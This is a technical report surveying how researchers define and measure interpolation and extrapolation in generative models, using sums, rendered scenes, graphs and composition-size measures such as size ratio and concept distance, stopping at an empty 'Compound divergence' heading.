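# Extrapolation and interpolation in generative models: measuring performance on longer compositions than those seen in training

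## Learned generators and compositions of different sizes

A generative model, or generator, is a machine-learning system that trains on examples of some kind of object, such as sentences, images or graphs, and then produces new objects of the same kind. Many such objects consist of pieces, such as the terms in a sum, the things on a table in a picture, or the nodes in a network. The outputs a user wants can have a different number of pieces than the training examples. Researchers call it extrapolation when they request objects with more pieces than any training example had, and interpolation when they stay within the sizes that occurred in training, although they disagree about the exact boundary between the two. Both belong to the study of generalization, which is how a model behaves on cases outside its training data. Size is a convenient property for studying generalization because an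 experimenter can set it exactly.

### How a generator produces an output

*An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Holderrieth and Erives, 2026), the notes to a course at MIT, describes generation as sampling from a probability distribution, because no single picture of a dog is the best one, and many are acceptable though far more are not. The data distribution gives each possible image a likelihood, which is higher for images that look more like a dog, and generating an image means drawing one at random from this distribution. Nobody can write the distribution down, but developers have a finite set of examples, which they treat as independent draws from it. They use these to train a neural network whose own samples should follow the same distribution as closely as possible.

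Usually the user also supplies a condition, such as a text prompt, and the generator samples from the distribution of objects that fit it. Some conditions allow many more outputs than others. A vast number of images fit "A dog running down a snowy hill", while "What is 3 + 4?" has one right answer, which should receive all the probability.

An autoregressive model, the usual kind of language model, writes its output from left to right. The output is a sequence of tokens (small units such as word fragments, digits or symbols), and the model rests on the chain rule of probability:

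p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) ⋯ p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A single network computes every factor on the right by taking the tokens so far and returning a probability for each possible next token. During training, the network receives complete, correct sequences and learns to predict the next token at every position in parallel, a procedure commonly called teacher forcing (*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, 2025). During generation, a program draws one token from the predicted probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text, so an early mistake becomes part of the context for everything after it. Generation time grows in proportion to the length of the output, and, as *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out, the left-to-right order makes it hard to revise earlier tokens. The formula does not limit n, so the procedure can in principle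 continue past any length seen in training, though the tokens it then produces may not be correct.

A diffusion model starts from random noise and works on the whole output at once. To train one, a developer takes a clean example z, draws an array ε of Gaussian noise of the same shape, and mixes them into a noisy version x = αz + βε. The weights α and β depend on a time t between 0 and 1. In the simplest scheme, α = t and β = 1 − t, so x is pure noise at time 0 and the clean example at time 1. The network receives x and t and learns to predict ε by minimising the squared error. In doing so it also learns the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy examples and points in the direction that raises the likelihood of x fastest. For a known z, x follows a Gaussian distribution centred on αz, whose score is −(x − αz)/β² = −ε/β. The network is not given z, so its best prediction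 is the average of ε over all the clean examples that could have produced x. Dividing that average by −β gives the score of the noisy data as a whole.

The same prediction also gives a denoised estimate, the expected clean example given x, which is (x + β² · score)/α. This is the source of the name "denoising diffusion". To generate a new example, a program draws fresh noise and takes many small steps from time 0 to time 1. It computes the direction of each step from the score and usually adds a little new noise. Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator of the same family, takes 50 steps. Adding Gaussian noise to a word makes no sense, so discrete versions for text replace tokens with random ones and learn to restore the originals.

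An autoregressive model produces a longer sequence for a longer sum, so its network has to run more times. An image diffusion model fills a pixel grid of the same shape whether the image contains one object or nine, and only the content changes.

### Parts, compositions and size

A composition is an object or computation built by combining simpler parts. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) defines it formally as a tuple of parts (p₁, …, pₖ), called primitives, paired with a rule r that applies to them. Its example is a small command language in which "jump twice and turn left" should give the actions JUMP JUMP LTURN. The parts are "jump" and "turn left", and the rule puts the results in order. Suppose a model has trained on "jump twice after run" (RUN JUMP JUMP) and "run and turn left" (RUN LTURN). These commands contain every part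 and rule that the new command needs, but not in this combination.

The new command is no larger than the old ones. Its output has three actions, as does one of the training outputs. This kind of test uses new combinations of a familiar size, whereas extrapolation means applying familiar parts and rules at a new size. The composition size is the number of parts, k in the definition above, and the training range is the set of sizes in the training data.

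What counts as a part depends on the task, and there is often more than one way to measure a composition's size. *COGITAO* (2025), a framework for experiments on visual reasoning, tests several of these measures separately. One experiment varies depth, training the model on tasks that apply one or two transformations to objects on a grid and testing it on tasks that chain three. Another trains on grids with one or two objects and tests on grids with three or four. Others enlarge the grid, from at most 15 by 15 cells to as many as 20 by 20, or enlarge each object while keeping the number of objects fixed. An experimenter therefore has to say which measures increased and which stayed fixed. It is not always possible to change only one property. For example, going from three objects to nine in a picture of fixed dimensions also makes the picture more crowded.

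### Three running examples

In the first example, from *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026), a model receives a list of n whole numbers between 0 and m − 1 and has to return their sum modulo m, the remainder after dividing the sum by m. For the list 2 1 0 3 4 and m = 5, the sum is 10 and the answer is 0. When m is 2, the list contains only zeros and ones, and the task is called parity. The answer is then 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even, so 1 0 1 1 gives 1. The parts are the numbers to be added, and the size is n, the length of the list.

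A person can do this task with very little memory by updating a running remainder at each number (2, 3, 3, 1, 0 in the case above). Researchers are interested in the task because it is a simple form of state tracking, which means following something through a series of changes, such as the position on a chessboard after each move or the value of a variable in a program. The model may have to give only the final answer, write out all the running remainders after reading the list, or give each remainder as the corresponding number arrives. Each format has exactly one correct output for a given list. For parity, blind guessing is right half the time, so 50 per cent accuracy shows no ability.

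The second example, a rendered scene, comes from *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025). The images come from CLEVR, a program that renders simple objects of various shapes, sizes and colours, and the generator is a diffusion model conditioned on the positions where objects should appear. These positions can be given as a 16 by 16 grid laid over the image, where each cell holds the number of objects whose centres fall inside it. For a scene with two objects, the grid normally contains two ones and 254 zeros. A correct output shows two objects with their centres in the marked cells. Everything else about the objects, including shape and colour, can vary, so a single condition has many correct outputs. The parts are the objects, and the size of the composition is their number, k. The parts are not entirely independent, because one object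 can hide another or cast a shadow on it.

The third is a graph, a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. Graphs can model social networks and molecules, among other things. *Efficient and Scalable Graph Generation through Iterative Local Expansion* (Bergmeister, Martinkus and colleagues, 2023) works with two kinds of graph whose defining properties can be checked. A planar graph can be drawn on paper without any edges crossing, and a tree is a connected graph without closed loops. Four nodes in a row, joined by three edges, form a tree. Adding an edge from the last node to the first makes a loop, so the graph is no longer a tree, though it is still planar. Here the parts are the nodes and the size is their number, n.

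Unlike in the other two examples, the graph generator gets no instructions beyond the number of nodes, and correctness depends on the whole graph. A tree with 64 nodes has 63 edges among 2,016 possible pairs of nodes, and a tree with 144 nodes has 143 edges among 10,296 pairs. Adding one edge to a tree creates a loop, and removing one splits the tree in two. If a generator made mistakes independently and at the same rate for every pair, it would therefore produce valid trees less often as the number of nodes grew.

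### The basic experiment

The same experiment suits all three examples. The experimenter trains the generator only on examples within a fixed size range, then tests it on new examples of the same sizes (an interpolation test) and on sizes above the largest one in training (an extrapolation test). For the sum, the experimenter might train on lists of 2 to 20 numbers, then test on new lists of up to 20 numbers and on lists of 30 or 40. Bradley trains on scenes with one to three objects, using 500,000 images for each count, and then supplies up to twelve positions. Bergmeister and colleagues train on 128 graphs with 32 to 64 nodes and have the generator produce graphs with 48 to 144 nodes, so one sweep covers both tests.

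The examples in the first test have to be new, since otherwise a model could pass by recalling its training data. For the sum, this is easy to arrange except at the shortest lengths. There are 3,125 lists of five numbers modulo 5 and about 95 trillion lists of twenty. No training set contains more than a tiny fraction of the lists of twenty, so a model that answers correctly on new ones has learned some regularity that extends beyond its training examples.

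One reason not to train on large examples as well is that they are more expensive. An autoregressive model needs more steps for a longer sequence, and the work done by a graph generator that considers every pair of nodes grows at least quadratically with the number of nodes. Holderrieth and Erives attribute the short clips of most current video generators to memory consumption, even though a system such as Meta's Movie Gen first compresses its videos eightfold in each of time, height and width. For text, the cost of training depends on the number of tokens. *The Imitation Game* (2025) uses short, medium and long reasoning problems, keeps the number of training samples fixed and varies the share of each length to find the mixture that reaches full performance on the fewest training tokens.

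Users do not keep to the lengths seen in training. A conversation, or a session in which an AI system operates a computer program, lasts as many turns as the task requires, and nobody knows that number beforehand. Ebrahimi and colleagues grant that, in principle, extrapolation would not matter if the training data covered every length that occurs in use. But it is hard to quantify how much data is enough, or how that amount depends on the length of the sequences and the number of states to be tracked.

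Ideally, a model's performance would not depend on the longest length seen in training. Success beyond the trained lengths is called length generalization. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) defines it strictly: for any tolerated error, there must be a problem size and a number of training examples beyond which the error stays within that tolerance on arbitrarily large problems. An experiment can test only a few sizes, so it can show that a model falls short of this ideal or that it succeeds at the sizes tested.

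Counting right answers is enough to measure extrapolation on sums, but a scene or a graph has many correct versions, so its correctness is harder to measure. The result also depends on how far beyond the training range the test reaches. Success inside that range does not guarantee success outside it. Bradley remarks that a model could fit scenes of one to three objects in many different ways. For example, one rule might draw an object at every marked position, while another does the same but stops after three. The two rules produce the same images for every scene in the training range and differ only when more than three positions are marked, so no interpolation test, however large, can tell them apart.

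## What counts as interpolation and what counts as extrapolation

Interpolation and extrapolation are easy to tell apart for measurements along a line. If someone knows a quantity at x = 2 and x = 4, estimating it at x = 3 is interpolation and estimating it at x = 5 is extrapolation. Sentences, images and graphs do not lie along a line, and researchers have extended the two terms to them in conflicting ways.

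Five cases illustrate the conflicts. A model trains on questions that take two or four steps to answer, then gets one that takes three. Another trains on questions that take two or three steps, then gets one that takes four. An image generator trains on faces with a clear smile or no smile and has to produce a slight smile. A model trains on pictures of digits turned by up to 60 degrees, then gets one turned by 150 degrees. A text generator trains on reviews that give two to four stars and has to write a five-star review.

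### The convex hull

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) counts a new example as interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the training examples or on its edge, and as extrapolation otherwise. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, Σ αᵢxᵢ, where every weight αᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to 1. For two points it is the segment that joins them, and for three it is a triangle. An image is also a point, with one coordinate for each pixel value. The paper distinguishes this kind of interpolation from the "interpolation regime", in which a model has zero training loss because it fits its training data exactly. Such a model can do well or badly on new examples, whether they lie inside the hull or outside it.

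Their main claim is that in more than about 100 dimensions, new examples almost never fall inside the hull. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) gives the intuition with a circle. The edges of the hull are chords that cut inside the curve, so each new point on the circle lies outside the hull of the earlier ones. In many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so points drawn from the whole ball behave much like points on the circle. A 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi covers the case where N training points and one new point are drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that the new point lies in the hull tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. At d = 100 that threshold is about 11 trillion points, and a 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 dimensions.

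Many researchers believe that images lie on a curved surface with only a few dimensions of its own, which might exempt them from this result. Balestriero and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data from a winding curve, where a single number fixes each point. The sample needed to keep new points inside the hull still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve. They also tested ResNet-18, an image classifier that describes each picture by 512 numbers, using a version trained on ImageNet photographs. They picked some of the 512 numbers at random and checked whether test photographs lay inside the hull of about a million training photographs. With 10 numbers, 90 per cent of the test photographs did, compared with 26 per cent with 20 numbers and 1 per cent with 30.

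Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every test image in two standard collections lies outside the convex hull of the training images in pixel space. For one of the collections, he found the same using the 64 numbers that a trained network computes just before its final classification. However, the images were only moderately far outside the hull, and he distinguishes this kind of extrapolation from leaving the scope of the training data altogether, as when a shoe classifier receives scans of liver tumours.

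Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that these measurements use the wrong coordinates. He imagines two artificial neurons that respond to a position on a line, each most strongly at its own preferred position. If the training set is two positions and the test set is positions between them, every test position lies inside the hull of the training set. But if the activity of one neuron is plotted against that of the other, the positions trace a curve. The test points then fall off the straight segment between the training points, so they all lie outside the hull, although the task is the same.

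To find the simpler coordinates in real classifiers, he trained a second network to compress the 128 activations of the last layer before the output into a few numbers and then reconstruct the activations. Four or eight numbers were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy, and in those coordinates almost all test images lay inside the hull. With 16 numbers, about half did, so he could compare images inside and outside it. Distance to the nearest training example predicted correct classification better than hull membership, which was not a reliable predictor across his networks and image datasets.

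*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) holds that both accounts are probably right, since most predictions can lie outside the hull and still be close to interpolation on the low-dimensional surface. But the dispute is about ordinary test images, which come from the same source as the training images and are mostly labeled correctly by good classifiers. If these count as extrapolation, so do all five cases above, and calling a test extrapolation no longer means there is anything unusual about it.

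The position grids that condition Bradley's scene generator are a precise example of this difficulty. With at most one object per cell, a grid is a list of 256 zeros and ones, which is a corner of a 256-dimensional cube. No corner of a cube is a weighted average of other corners, so a new grid with three ones lies outside the hull of the training grids, even if thousands of them also have three ones. It also lies outside the hull of grids with two and four ones, although 3 lies between 2 and 4.

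### Hyperpolation

The philosopher Toby Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, divides the region outside the convex hull into two parts. He uses the affine hull, which allows negative weights and weights above 1 as long as they add up to 1. The affine hull of two points is the whole line through them. Ord uses "extrapolation" for estimating a value outside the convex hull but inside the affine hull, and "hyperpolation" for estimating a value outside both. If all the data lie on a line in a plane, estimating a value anywhere off that line is hyperpolation.

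As a mathematical problem, this has infinitely many solutions, but so do interpolation and extrapolation. In all three, people narrow the choice by preferring simple or smooth answers. Ord's example is a lamp that throws a patch of light with a hyperbolic edge on a wall. Someone who sees only the wall can work out the cone of light that fills the room, because the cone is a simpler shape than its hyperbolic slice.

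Ord's distinction between extrapolation and hyperpolation gives odd results for compositions. If Bradley's generator trained only on single objects, the entries of every training grid would add up to 1, as would those of every affine combination, so a scene with two objects would require hyperpolation. This changes if the training set also includes two-object scenes. Adding the grid with an object in cell A to the grid with an object in cell B and subtracting the grid with both gives the empty grid, and the weights add up to 1. With the empty grid available, affine combinations can reach any grid, so a scene with twelve objects counts as extrapolation. The summing task gives a different result. Suppose an experimenter trains on lists of up to 20 numbers and fills the unused places, up to 40, with a fixed value. The last 20 places never vary in training, so a list of 30 is hyperpolation however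 many lengths the training data include. The category therefore depends on how someone chose to represent the objects.

### The support of the training distribution

*Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) instead defines extrapolation as prediction for inputs outside the support of the training distribution, meaning the set of examples to which that distribution gives non-zero probability. The support depends on the process that produced the training data, whereas the hull depends on the particular sample. A new photograph from the same source lies outside the hull but inside the support. For sums of 2 to 20 numbers drawn at random, every list of 20 is inside the support, including the trillions that no training set contains, and every list of 21 is outside. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) does not separate the two boundaries. It cites the hull argument as a motive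 for methods that predict outside the support, although an example outside the hull can still be inside the support.

Experimenters know the support of their data when they write the program that generates it, but not when they collect photographs. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) uses a softer boundary and describes interpolation as prediction in regions where the training data are dense enough, which requires someone to choose a density threshold.

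Outside the support of the training data, the data alone do not determine the right answer. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* calls the problem ill-posed unless we assume some relation between the training cases and the new ones. Bradley's two rules for drawing marked objects, one of which stops after three, are an example.

The support can also have holes. If the training questions take two or four steps, a three-step question has probability zero, just as a five-step question does, so both count as extrapolation. A combination that never occurs in training is also outside the support, even if each of its parts does occur. Researchers use the term compositional support to distinguish such combinations from cases with new values. Two distributions over several factors have compositional support if each factor, taken alone, has the same set of possible values in both. For example, if the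 training data contains only smiling people with long hair and frowning people with short hair, a smiling person with short hair is a new combination of familiar values.

Whether a case counts as interpolation or extrapolation depends on the choice of factors. If each cell of Bradley's grid is a factor, a scene with nine objects has no new factor values, because every cell holds a zero or a one, as in training. If the number of objects is a factor, nine is a value that never occurred in training.

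### The range of one variable

The last point suggests choosing a variable, recording its smallest and largest training values, and calling everything between them interpolation. *Compositional Generalization with Grounded Language Models* (Wold, Simon and colleagues, 2024) did this for yes-or-no questions about a fictitious university, stored as a graph of people, courses and papers joined by relations. To answer a question, the model had to follow a chain of relations, and the number of relations in the chain is the number of hops. "Does s teach a course that has a student named e?" takes two hops, and asking whether the course has a student supervised by e takes three.

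The models combined a language model with a network that processes the graph. Each experiment used 10,000 training questions and 2,000 test questions. Half the answers were yes and half were no, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Each table entry gives the range of average scores across four model designs.

| Hops in the test | Accuracy after training on the same number of hops | Accuracy after training on other numbers of hops |
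|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92–98% | 60–64% (trained on 3 and 4) |
| 3 | 71–85% | 64–67% (trained on 2 and 4) |
| 4 | 62–69% | 59–62% (trained on 2 and 3) |

The interpolation test, with three hops, gave the best scores in the last column, but only by a few points, and Wold and colleagues call the overall performance poor in all three tests. Training on both shorter and longer questions did not ensure that the models could handle three hops. The last column can be misleading without the first. Four-hop questions are hard even for models that trained on them, partly because there are 188 possible chains of four relations and only 23 of two, which leaves fewer examples of each four-relation chain. The low score for extrapolation to four hops therefore reflects the difficulty of that length as well as its absence from training. The largest loss came from extrapolating down to two hops, the easiest length.

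*Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations* (Deschenaux, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2024) reports that a diffusion model can generate faces with slight smiles "zero-shot", meaning without having seen any in training. The researchers placed faces on a scale from 0 (no smile) to 1 (a clear smile) and trained the model on 60,000 faces near the two ends, after using five classifiers to filter out doubtful ones. With ordinary sampling, the model also produced faces near the two ends. To get slight smiles, the researchers used a separate classifier, trained on the same extreme faces, to push each step of generation towards "smiling" and "not smiling" at once. The generated faces then spread over the whole scale, and the divergence between their distribution and an even spread fell from 3.5 to 0.61, where zero would be a perfect match.

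Another classifier supplied these scores, and a score near the middle can mean an ambiguous picture as well as a slight smile. Black hair in strong light, for example, could score midway between blond and black. A simpler test that avoids this problem used training images that each showed one white circle, in either the left or right fifth of the picture. With both pushes, an average of 78 per cent of the generated images had a circle in the region between, where no training image had one. The method worked less well for the rotation of objects in three dimensions. These results are interpolation by the range definition and extrapolation by the support definition. Deschenaux and colleagues use the range definition because the training data leave a gap.

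In *Learning Extrapolative Sequence Transformations from Markov Chains*, Hager, Khan and colleagues (2025) used a random search to find edits that made reviews more positive or more negative. The scorer guiding the search had seen only reviews with two to four stars, so one-star and five-star reviews were outside its range. They then trained a language model to make such edits directly. In 92.5 per cent of cases, the model's reviews reached at least four stars when it made them more positive, or at most two when it made them more negative. They reached five stars or one star, respectively, in 73.4 per cent of cases, according to a second scorer that had seen all ratings.

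This range describes only the reviews used in the experiment. The language model had already trained on a lot of ordinary text, which probably included enthusiastic reviews. The researchers left general-purpose chat models out of this comparison because those had almost certainly trained on five-star reviews. Anyone who calls a test of a pretrained model extrapolation has to name the training data that set the range.

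### Interpolation in another representation

The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) says that a model interpolates when an input is similar to what it learned from the training set. Similarity depends on how one describes the inputs. In 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that deep learning works only between its training points, while human thinking goes beyond them. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich replied that no method extrapolates, and that apparent extrapolation is interpolation in a representation that makes the old and new cases look the same.

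*Extrapolation in NLP* (Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues, 2018) uses a task that Marcus had proposed. A network takes a whole number from 0 to 31 as five binary digits and has to return the same number. It trains only on even numbers, whose last digit is always 0, and is tested on odd numbers. A one-layer network learned the training cases almost perfectly but had a mean squared error of 0.99 on the odd numbers. The researchers then converted the five digits into a single numerical value before training. In that form, 7 lies between 6 and 8, and the error on odd numbers fell below 0.00001. In Ord's terms, this turned hyperpolation into interpolation, except for 31, which is larger than any training example.

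Mitchell and colleagues do not accept Dietterich's conclusion. They cite Edmond Halley, who in 1705 used Newton's law of gravity to predict the return of a comet with an orbital period of about 75 years, twice as long as any that Newton had known. One can call this interpolation, since the comet obeys the same law as the planets, but only after finding the law. Any successful prediction can be redescribed in some such way with hindsight, so this use of the word does not help to decide in advance which tests are difficult. *Can machines learn density functionals?* (2025), a review of machine learning in quantum chemistry, openly accepts that one can tell whether a case was interpolation only after the model has proved accurate on it.

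The digit turned by 150 degrees is a more useful example of the same idea, because the redescription comes before the model is built. If training includes turns of up to 60 degrees, 150 degrees is outside the range, but three turns of 50 degrees produce it. Dinh and Deny (2026) built a classifier on this principle in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*. An encoder converts the picture into 70 numbers, and multiplying them by a matrix, called the operator, corresponds to turning the picture by 36 degrees. The classifier was trained on digits turned by 0, 36 and 72 degrees in either direction. Each training step took two copies of a digit at different angles, applied the inverse of the operator as many times as each angle required, and adjusted the network so that the two results agreed.

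The angle is unknown at test time, so the program tries each possible number of turns and keeps the one whose result best matches stored examples of upright digits. With the operator, accuracy stayed nearly level around the whole circle, with some loss outside the trained angles, whereas without it accuracy was high within those angles and fell steeply outside them. In one version the network learned the operator itself, given only that 70 applications should return to the starting point. The model recognises digits but does not generate them. Dinh and Deny say there is no theory yet of how far a learned operator stays accurate beyond its training range.

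Longer compositions have the same structure. A fourth hop is one more relation of a familiar kind, and the twenty-first number in a sum needs the same update of the remainder as the twentieth, so neither test contains anything new in this representation. Good results on the training sizes do not show whether a particular network uses such a representation.

Besserve, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models*, define extrapolation for generators as going beyond the training support, or its hull, by changing one internal component and keeping the others fixed. In one demonstration, they altered the last layer of a face generator so that it produced fluorescent hair without changing the haircut. In a smaller one, a generator draws a pair of eyes in two stages. The first sets the distance between the eyes, and the second draws the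 shape of each eye. Stretching the first stage moves the eyes further apart. But many other pairs of stages produce exactly the same training images, and stretching one of those can give pictures that differ from the true ones, so a perfect fit to the training data does not show which pair the generator has learned.

### Composition size as the boundary

All five cases are outside the training data when judged by the hull or the support, and all five can be inside it under a suitable representation. The range of a named variable separates them, with the three-step question and the slight smile inside, and the four-step question, the 150-degree turn and the five-star review outside. An experimenter can also fix this range before training and check it without looking inside the model. Angles need care because they wrap around, so 150 degrees also lies between 60 and −60 going the other way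 round the circle.

Composition size avoids this difficulty because it is a count. This report therefore keeps the definition from the basic experiment, with interpolation tests inside the range of training sizes and extrapolation tests above it. If the training sizes have a gap, as when a model trains on two and four hops but not three, a test in the gap still counts as interpolation. It demands more of the model than a test at a size seen in training, so the two need separate scores.

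Tests below the smallest training size, such as two hops after training on three and four, count as neither interpolation nor extrapolation. The definition also leaves out new combinations of familiar parts at a familiar size, and changes in qualities such as colour, angle or rating that can vary without changing the number of parts. It treats lists of 21 and 200 numbers alike when the training lists had at most 20, although a list of 200 is much further from the training data.

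## How far a test composition lies from the training data

If a model was trained on lists of up to 20 numbers, a measure of distance would show how much further a list of 200 lies from the training data than a list of 21. It would also let experimenters compare tests on different tasks and see whether results worsen steadily as the distance grows. Researchers have proposed several such measures, but these often give conflicting results for the same test because a composition can be new in more than one way.

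### New combinations and larger compositions

Researchers call the ability to handle new combinations of known parts systematicity, such as understanding "brown cat" after learning "brown dog" and "black cat". They call the ability to handle compositions larger than any seen before productivity. Chang, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Automatically Composing Representation Transformations as a Means for Generalization*, set a separate challenge for each, but their longest test combined the two. Their networks read an arithmetic expression in one language and gave the answer in another. Training covered expressions of length two to five and 20 of the 25 possible language pairs, and the tests used the other five pairs at lengths five and ten. An ordinary recurrent network failed at length ten even with ten times more data, but it is unclear from that score alone how much of the failure came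 from the length and how much from the new language pairs.

In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) trained models to apply chains of operations to strings of letters. The operation "swap" exchanges the first and last letters, "repeat" writes a string twice and "append" joins two strings, so "append swap F G H , repeat I J" gives H G F I J I J. On new examples like those in training, a recurrent network gave exactly the right answer 79 per cent of the time, a convolutional network 85 per cent and a transformer, the design behind most current language models, 92 per cent.

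To test systematicity, the researchers removed from the training data every expression in which one of four pairs of operations, such as "swap repeat", occurred side by side. The networks' accuracy fell to 53, 56 and 72 per cent on expressions that contained these pairs. One possible reason is that a network learns a common pair of operations as a single unit. An expression that the experimenter sees as a new combination of familiar parts may then contain a unit that was absent from the training data.

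In the productivity test, three models trained on expressions with at most eight operations reached accuracies of 30, 31 and 50 per cent on expressions with nine or more. The size of an expression can also be measured by its depth (how many operations sit inside one another) or its length in tokens, and these measures give different estimates of how far the test expressions lie from the training data.

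| Measure of size | Training range | Test range | Largest test value ÷ largest training value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of operations | 1–8 | 9–35 | 4.4 |
| Depth | 1–8 | 4–17 | 2.1 |
| Length in tokens | 3–53 | 14–71 | 1.3 |

The experimenters split the data by number of operations, so only that number separates the training set from the test set. Many test expressions fall within the training range for length and depth.

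The choice of measure also affects the conclusion. Large expressions are hard even for a network trained on them, so Hupkes and colleagues took a recurrent network, a convolutional network and a transformer, each trained on small expressions, and compared them with copies trained on all sizes. At equal length or depth, the networks trained on small expressions did worse at almost every value, and the researchers concluded that all three struggle with larger expressions. At an equal number of operations, however, only the transformer did clearly worse than its copy, and the other two scored about the same as theirs. This is probably because a test expression of 20 tokens has at least nine operations, while an ordinary expression of that length usually has fewer, so the test expressions are harder than ordinary ones of equal length. Much of the drop for the recurrent and convolutional networks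 therefore seems to come from the difficulty of expressions with many operations, and would have occurred even with large training examples.

### Tree shape at a fixed size

Two expressions with the same number of parts can also differ in difficulty. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. With 4, 3, 2 and 2 and the target 16, one solution is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. They used reinforcement learning to train language models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three or four numbers. The models tried out answers and received rewards, mainly for correct ones.

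A solution can be drawn as a tree, with the last operation at the root and its two operands as branches. The expressions (9 − 3) × (2 + 2), (8 ÷ 2 + 2) × 4 and 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) all equal 24 and all use four numbers. In the balanced one, each branch holds two numbers. The left-heavy one has three numbers on the left and one on the right, and the right-heavy one has the reverse. The researchers recorded how often a solution of each shape was correct when a model produced it. These are the averages for four-number puzzles whose last operation is a subtraction or a division:

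| Last operation and shape | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, left-heavy | 81% | 78% | 84% |
| Subtraction, balanced | 92% | 89% | 90% |
| Subtraction, right-heavy | 73% | 76% | 86% |
| Division, left-heavy | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Division, balanced | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Division, right-heavy | 61% | 76% | 80% |

Balanced solutions were the most reliable in every column, and right-heavy ones the least reliable in all but one. Depth accounts for part of this. A balanced four-number solution has two levels of operations, the same as a three-number solution, while the unbalanced ones have three. Left-heavy and right-heavy solutions have the same depth, and Park and colleagues attribute the difference between them to the order of writing. To produce 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) from left to right, a model has to write "8 ÷" before the harder part in brackets.

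When the researchers trained models on example solutions instead of rewards, the models learned the shapes in a different order, so a shape's difficulty depends on the training method as well as on the expression. The researchers also had to build their own training set, with roughly equal numbers of puzzles for each pattern of operations, because 18 of the 114 patterns never appeared in a sample of 10,000 puzzles from an existing set. A model trained on that set could fail on a pattern for lack of examples.

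### The size ratio

The simplest measure of distance is the size of the test composition divided by the largest size in training. In the basic experiment, this ratio is 2 for lists of 40 numbers (40 ÷ 20), 4 for scenes with twelve objects (12 ÷ 3) and 2.25 for graphs with 144 nodes (144 ÷ 64). Anyone can compute it without knowing the model or the rest of the data, but it depends on how size is measured, and the string-operation experiment has three different ratios for this reason.

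Test compositions can also have many new structures when the ratio is small. Countdown has 96 patterns of operations with four numbers, 558 with five and 3,494 with six. The ratio of five numbers to four is only 1.25, but none of the 558 five-number patterns occurred in training. The smallest of the three models was correct on 82 per cent of its attempts at four-number puzzles, 36 per cent at five numbers and 10 per cent at six. With 32 attempts at each puzzle, it solved 94, 68 and 41 per cent of puzzles at least once.

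The ratio of test length to training length does not reflect the absolute length of the training examples. Extending the range from 10 to 20 gives the same ratio as extending it from 1,000 to 2,000, but theory suggests that the two can be very different. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) treats fixed-precision transformers, which store every internal number with a limited number of digits. Such a network can be described as a machine with a finite number of states. Once the training strings are long enough to reach all the states, longer strings reach no new ones. If the learned model then matches the correct one on every string up to that threshold, it also matches it on all longer strings.

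The threshold is of little use as a practical measure. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can compute such a threshold for transformers in general, even for a simplified version with two layers. They found a computable threshold for fixed-precision transformers, but it is exponentially large, and they proved that this is the best possible. A sequence model trained on lists of 20 numbers is probably far below it.

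### Concept distance

Some compositions differ in their attributes rather than their size. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana et al., 2023) defines the concept distance between two classes of images as the number of attributes in which they differ. A new class's distance from the training data is its distance from the nearest training class.

One study trained diffusion models on images of a single circle or triangle that was red or blue and large or small. In the basic setup, the training data contain large red circles and three classes that each change one attribute: large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. Large blue triangles, small red triangles and small blue circles differ from the nearest training class in one attribute, so they are at distance 1, and small blue triangles are at distance 2. The models learned to draw the training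 classes first, then those at distance 1, and finally the one at distance 2.

Okawa and colleagues call the distance a "null model", a neutral starting point, because it gives every attribute the same weight even though the attributes differ in kind. It also ignores how often each attribute value occurs in the training data. In their experiments, combinations of rarer values took considerably more training steps to learn, although their distance did not change.

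*Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) later examined why the order follows the distance. It replaces images with clusters of points, arranged like the classes above, and trains a network to return each point it receives. This task is simple enough to analyse mathematically, and it reproduces and helps explain the order seen in diffusion models. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) reports that a diffusion model can learn a new combination before any prompt will produce it. During this stage, researchers can still get the right image by changing the model's internal values directly. A distant combination may therefore first appear in response to a prompt some time after the model became able to draw it.

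Like compositional support, this distance depends on the choice of factors. If the number of objects is a single factor, scenes with four and twelve objects are both at distance 1 from a scene with three. If each cell of Bradley's grid is a factor, the scene with twelve objects is at distance at least 9.

### Compound divergence

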